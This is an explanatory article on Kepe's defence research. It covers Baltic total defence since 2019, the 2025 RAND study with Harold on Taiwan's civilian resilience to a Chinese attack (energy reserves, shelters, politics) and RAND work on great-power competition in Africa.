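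Conscription is the clearest change since then. Latvia abolished it in 2007, and its government later argued that it lacked the instructors and buildings to bring it back. Latvia restored conscription after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Building the Reserves on the NATO Forefront* (Zwiefelhofer and Procházka, 2025) describes all three Baltic states as building their reserves around total defence. The 2019 team had sought advice from Finland and Sweden as neutral neighbours. Both have since joined NATO, which should make it easier to reinforce the region.

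The war in Ukraine has supported both Kepe's argument and the objection to it. In the southern city of Kherson, residents protested openly in the first weeks of occupation in 2022, and Russian forces suppressed the protests with violence and detentions. Some residents kept passing information to Ukraine's army, whose advance forced the Russians to leave that November. Civilians helped the army free the city, much as Kepe and her co-authors would have expected.

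Other parts of Ukraine have been occupied for years, far longer than the months or single year that Binnendijk and Kepe assumed. According to an article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, total defence has become more urgent for small states since 2022, but academic research on whether it works remains limited.

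## How has Kepe applied this work to Taiwan and other regions?

In July 2025, RAND published *Building Taiwan's Resilience*, in which Kepe applied the questions from her Baltic research to Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 24 million people that China claims as its own. She wrote it with Scott Harold, who studies China and East Asia at RAND. The study examines how well Taiwan's civilians could withstand an act of war by China and how they could prepare better. On the RAND podcast that September, Harold called himself the regional specialist and Kepe the "functional expert". RAND does not name the study's sponsor in its newsletter, its shop description or the podcast.

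### How Kepe and Harold assessed Taiwan

Kepe and Harold started with Finland, Sweden, the Baltic states, Israel, NATO and the EU, which they saw as leaders in preparing a whole society for war. They combined these models with Taiwan's own resilience categories to produce seven areas. They also interviewed dozens of officials, civic leaders and other experts from Taiwan, the United States and Europe.

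*Taiwan's Resilience to an Attack by China* (2025), a RAND newsletter item, repeats the definition of civilian resilience used by Kepe and her colleagues, which covers only war and its aftermath. The attack could be a blockade, missile strikes or an invasion. Kepe said they did not choose one or two specific military scenarios, whereas the 2019 Baltic team wrote seven and costed the equipment for them. Working without specific scenarios suits a broad search for gaps, but it makes it hard to estimate how much food, fuel or blood Taiwan needs to store.

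On the podcast, the two researchers raised problems in most of the seven areas. Kepe added that cybersecurity affects all of them.

| Area | Problem raised on the podcast | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological resilience and social cohesion | No shared view of the threat from China | Kepe |
| Health and welfare | Dependence on imported medicines | Kepe |
| Critical infrastructure and vital services | Fuel tanks exposed to air raids and sabotage | Kepe |
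| Continuity of government | China could claim that Taiwan's leaders had fled or died | Harold |
| Transport and mobility | None in detail | – |
| Food and water | Most people probably have no large stocks at home | Harold |
| External networks | Vulnerable undersea cables and too few satellite links | Both |

### Strengths and weaknesses

RAND lists a history of volunteering, long experience of natural disasters and a modern health care system among Taiwan's strengths. Kepe particularly emphasised civil society. Voluntary groups teach everyone from children to retired people first aid, home stockpiling and how to recognise disinformation. She also counted the government's interest as a strength, because resilience needs government planning and money. She said the government's efforts and those of civil society were not yet connected.

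According to Harold, volunteers told the researchers in interviews that they were learning to treat wounds but had no idea how the government would use them in a crisis. Many ministries said national defence had never been their job, and that they did not know how China might target their staff, buildings or sector.

Harold considered politics the greatest weakness. The parties that led the legislature had described resilience work as preparation for a declaration of independence, which could lead to war. Kepe gave the related explanation that people in Taiwan disagree about what relations with China should be, and therefore about the danger and whether it is worth preparing for.

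Taiwan has declared a very large number of shelters, but Kepe said that many are inaccessible, even where a street sign points to one, and that many suit other emergencies better than air raids.

Kepe grouped her recommendations under mindset, training and capabilities, and admitted that they might sound "a little bit vague" at first. By mindset she meant believing that preparation is worthwhile, which governments could encourage by making preparation prestigious. Training would teach ordinary people survival skills and managers of companies and public institutions how to handle a crisis. Capabilities are physical necessities such as stocked shelters, blood, medicines and the means to repair the power network. Asked for a single priority, she declined to choose among the three because supplies are little use to people who do not know how to use them. Harold chose awareness, early preparation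 and agreement between the political parties.

### Energy, from the threat to the remedy

Taiwan's energy supply shows how these recommendations would work. Harold distinguished two ways China could cut it off. In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would divert ships for inspection and present this as law enforcement, leaving Taiwan or the United States to decide whether to use force first. In a blockade, which is an act of war, China's armed forces would try to stop anything from reaching the island.

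Hsiao and Glaser (2026) cover energy, medical care and digital communications in *Taiwan's Push for Societal Resilience*, a progress report for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institution in Washington. They report that Taiwan imported almost 96 per cent of its energy in 2024. The law sets minimum reserves of each main fuel, and although the exact stocks are secret, outside estimates put them above the minimum.

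| Fuel | Legal minimum | Estimated reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 90 days | About 146 days |
| Coal | 30 days | 40–42 days |
| Liquefied natural gas | 11 days, rising to 14 in 2027 | 12–14 days |

The large oil reserve makes Taiwan look safer than it is, because it generates most of its electricity from gas and coal. Renewables produced only 11.7 per cent in 2024, against a target of 20 per cent for 2025.

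Taiwan's government has begun to prepare. In December 2024, it held a tabletop exercise in which Chinese inspections delayed fuel tankers while sabotage at a substation cut off local power. In 2025, local governments practised their response to attacks on energy sites, including missile strikes on gas facilities in Taichung. Taiwan also has a peacetime plan for rationing electricity, which officials are adapting for a blockade or war.

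Rationing could make reserves last much longer, though exactly how much longer is uncertain. The chairman of Taipower, Taiwan's state electricity company, says industry accounts for two-thirds of consumption. If so, closing all industry at once would stretch about 40 days of reserves to 120. But according to official energy statistics, the share is just over 55 per cent, which would give only about 90 days. Some ministries are aiming for six months, well above either estimate.

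The government would also have to decide when to start rationing electricity. Closing factories during a brief quarantine could badly damage the economy for nothing, but waiting too long could use up fuel needed later. The existing rules allow cuts of up to 15 per cent of industrial use and do not explicitly cover war. The president can issue an emergency decree, but the legislature must ratify it within ten days. When the economics ministry tried in 2020 to add "political and economic factors" to the grounds for rationing, opposition politicians objected. The political division that Harold described could therefore delay a decision about electricity during a crisis.

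Kepe concentrated on whether the fuel would survive an attack. Taiwan keeps much of it in tanks above ground or only partly buried, so she recommended stronger protection for infrastructure on the island and for its links abroad. She also wanted Taiwan to be able to repair its energy network. The electricity supply would remain vulnerable even if the tanks were protected, because power runs from south to north along three main lines and through three hubs. In 2022, a fault at one power plant left five million households without electricity. The previous president, Tsai Ing-wen, had pledged NT$564.5 billion over ten years to strengthen the grid and make it less centralised.

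### What carries over from Europe and Ukraine

Kepe sees Taiwan as one of the latest countries to prepare its whole society for war, following Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states. She learned from Ukraine that an active, well-prepared civil society matters a great deal. She also said she had learned from her research not to underestimate people, and that governments should have difficult conversations with them about what could happen. In 2019, Baltic officials had worried that too much information might cause panic. According to Hsiao and Glaser, President Lai Ching-te has been franker with the public about China than his predecessors were.

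The main difference she identified is geography. Finland and Israel could also have trouble bringing in supplies, but a blockaded island has no land border through which to receive them. Ukraine has received much of its aid by road and rail through neighbouring countries, so its experience is more useful for learning how to keep a society running under attack than how to keep it supplied.

Outside help is also less certain for Taiwan than for the Baltic states, which belong to NATO. In her Baltic research, Kepe assumed that allied troops would come. Taiwan has no equivalent treaty, and only about 12 countries formally recognise it. Hsiao and Glaser expect that only the United States would be likely to intervene directly against an invasion, and they doubt that a temporary quarantine would be enough to make it do so.

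Armed civilian resistance, a large part of the 2019 Baltic report, would be much harder to organise in Taiwan. Harold explained that almost nobody there has a gun except the armed forces, the police, criminal groups and some Indigenous hunters. Civilians who want to learn to fight mostly train with air guns. He cited surveys in which more than half of respondents said they would be willing to fight, but acknowledged that the question is hypothetical. Kepe and Osburg's estimate of Baltic volunteers also relied on a hypothetical question.

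Kepe wanted the United States to help Taiwan sort through conflicting foreign advice. Harold's suggestions were more political, including that US representatives in Taipei could explain publicly that many threatened countries are building resilience, which would make it easier for the opposition to support the work. Senior Taiwanese officials told the researchers that they were not asking for material aid, but some might later welcome help with satellite communications.

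### Progress since the study

Hsiao and Glaser found much the same main weaknesses as Kepe and Harold: Taiwan depends heavily on imports, party politics could delay decisions, and the government had not yet given everyone outside it a clear role. For instance, Hsiao and Glaser reported that officials had discussed rationing informally with parts of industry but still needed a formal channel.

According to Harold, the government fully committed to resilience work in the summer of 2024, after some smaller steps in earlier years. But Hsiao and Glaser trace community disaster networks back to a 1999 earthquake, and list a mobilisation agency created under a 2021 law and a 2022 civil defence handbook. The accounts are compatible if Harold meant preparation for war specifically, since Taiwan's earlier governments mostly spoke of natural disasters. In June 2024, Lai set up a committee of officials,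 business people, academics and civic groups that meets quarterly to oversee resilience.

Kepe also appears to disagree with Hsiao and Glaser about shelters, probably because they are describing different kinds. Kepe spoke of a very large number of air-raid shelters, many of them unusable. Hsiao and Glaser report that the government has identified 4,520 temporary shelters with room for about three million people, or 12.76 per cent of the population, but these figures don't resolve her complaint about access and design. The government has also chosen 5,953 sites to distribute food, water and other basic supplies.

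The clearest sign of change is the special budget that the legislature passed in October 2025, a month after the podcast, with about NT$150 billion for resilience. This suggests that the opposition parties will fund at least some of the work, whatever they say about its purpose.

Hsiao and Glaser relied on more than two dozen interviews, mainly with officials, company representatives and members of Lai's committee. Taiwan's foreign ministry and its representative office in Washington helped pay for the research. The choice of interviewees and the funding could bias the research in the government's favour, but Hsiao and Glaser criticise its energy planning, and their findings on missed targets and gaps in the law are specific enough to check.

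Exercises have since become more demanding. *Taiwan's Whole of Society Approach to Combat Readiness* (Kuo and Wiley, 2026) describes drills that year in which the president and civilians practised evacuation and organisers simulated internet blackouts. An opinion article in CommonWealth Magazine, *Taiwan Should Test Its Resilience Plans Until They Break* (2026), credits the 2026 exercises with significant progress in building the necessary systems, but argues that the next stage should test how those systems adapt under stress.

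### Great-power competition in Africa

Kepe's profile at Georgetown University also lists great-power competition and grey-zone challenges in different parts of the world. She is the first of eight authors on a RAND report about Africa, one of four volumes that the headquarters of the US Air Force commissioned. *Great-Power Competition and Conflict in Africa* (Kepe, Treyger, Curriden et al., 2023) examines where the United States, China and Russia compete for influence on the continent, where that rivalry might lead to armed conflict, and what this would mean for US forces.

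The summary volume, *Great-Power Competition and Conflict in the 21st Century* (Cohen, Treyger and colleagues, 2023), explains the method, which the researchers also applied to the Middle East and Latin America. They collected data on 16 variables that measure how each power seeks diplomatic, informational, military and economic influence. They used these data to estimate the potential for competition in each country, then added measures of its potential for conflict. Finally, they used interviews and written sources to work out how the powers might become involved in particular wars. Their African cases were Nigeria and Mozambique.

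Cohen and colleagues found that China's influence was growing across the three regions, and Russia's to a lesser extent, but that the United States remained the strongest military power for the time being. They expected competition to centre on countries that had long been regional powers. They concluded that rivalry alone would probably not start a war, and that the great powers might be less inclined than in the Cold War to treat every gain for one side as a loss for the other. Chinese, Russian and US forces could then be involved in the same conflict without backing opposite sides, and would need ways to avoid clashing by accident. The researchers found several plausible wars in Latin America in which the United States would be on the opposite side from Russia or China, but did not single out Africa in the same way.

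The variables measure attempts to gain influence, so a high score does not show that a power has succeeded. The team finished the work in September 2021 and did not revise it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the findings are older than their publication date suggests. Cohen and colleagues recommended that the United States maintain its access agreements in all three regions. In 2024, Niger's military government forced US troops to leave the country, where they had operated a large drone base.
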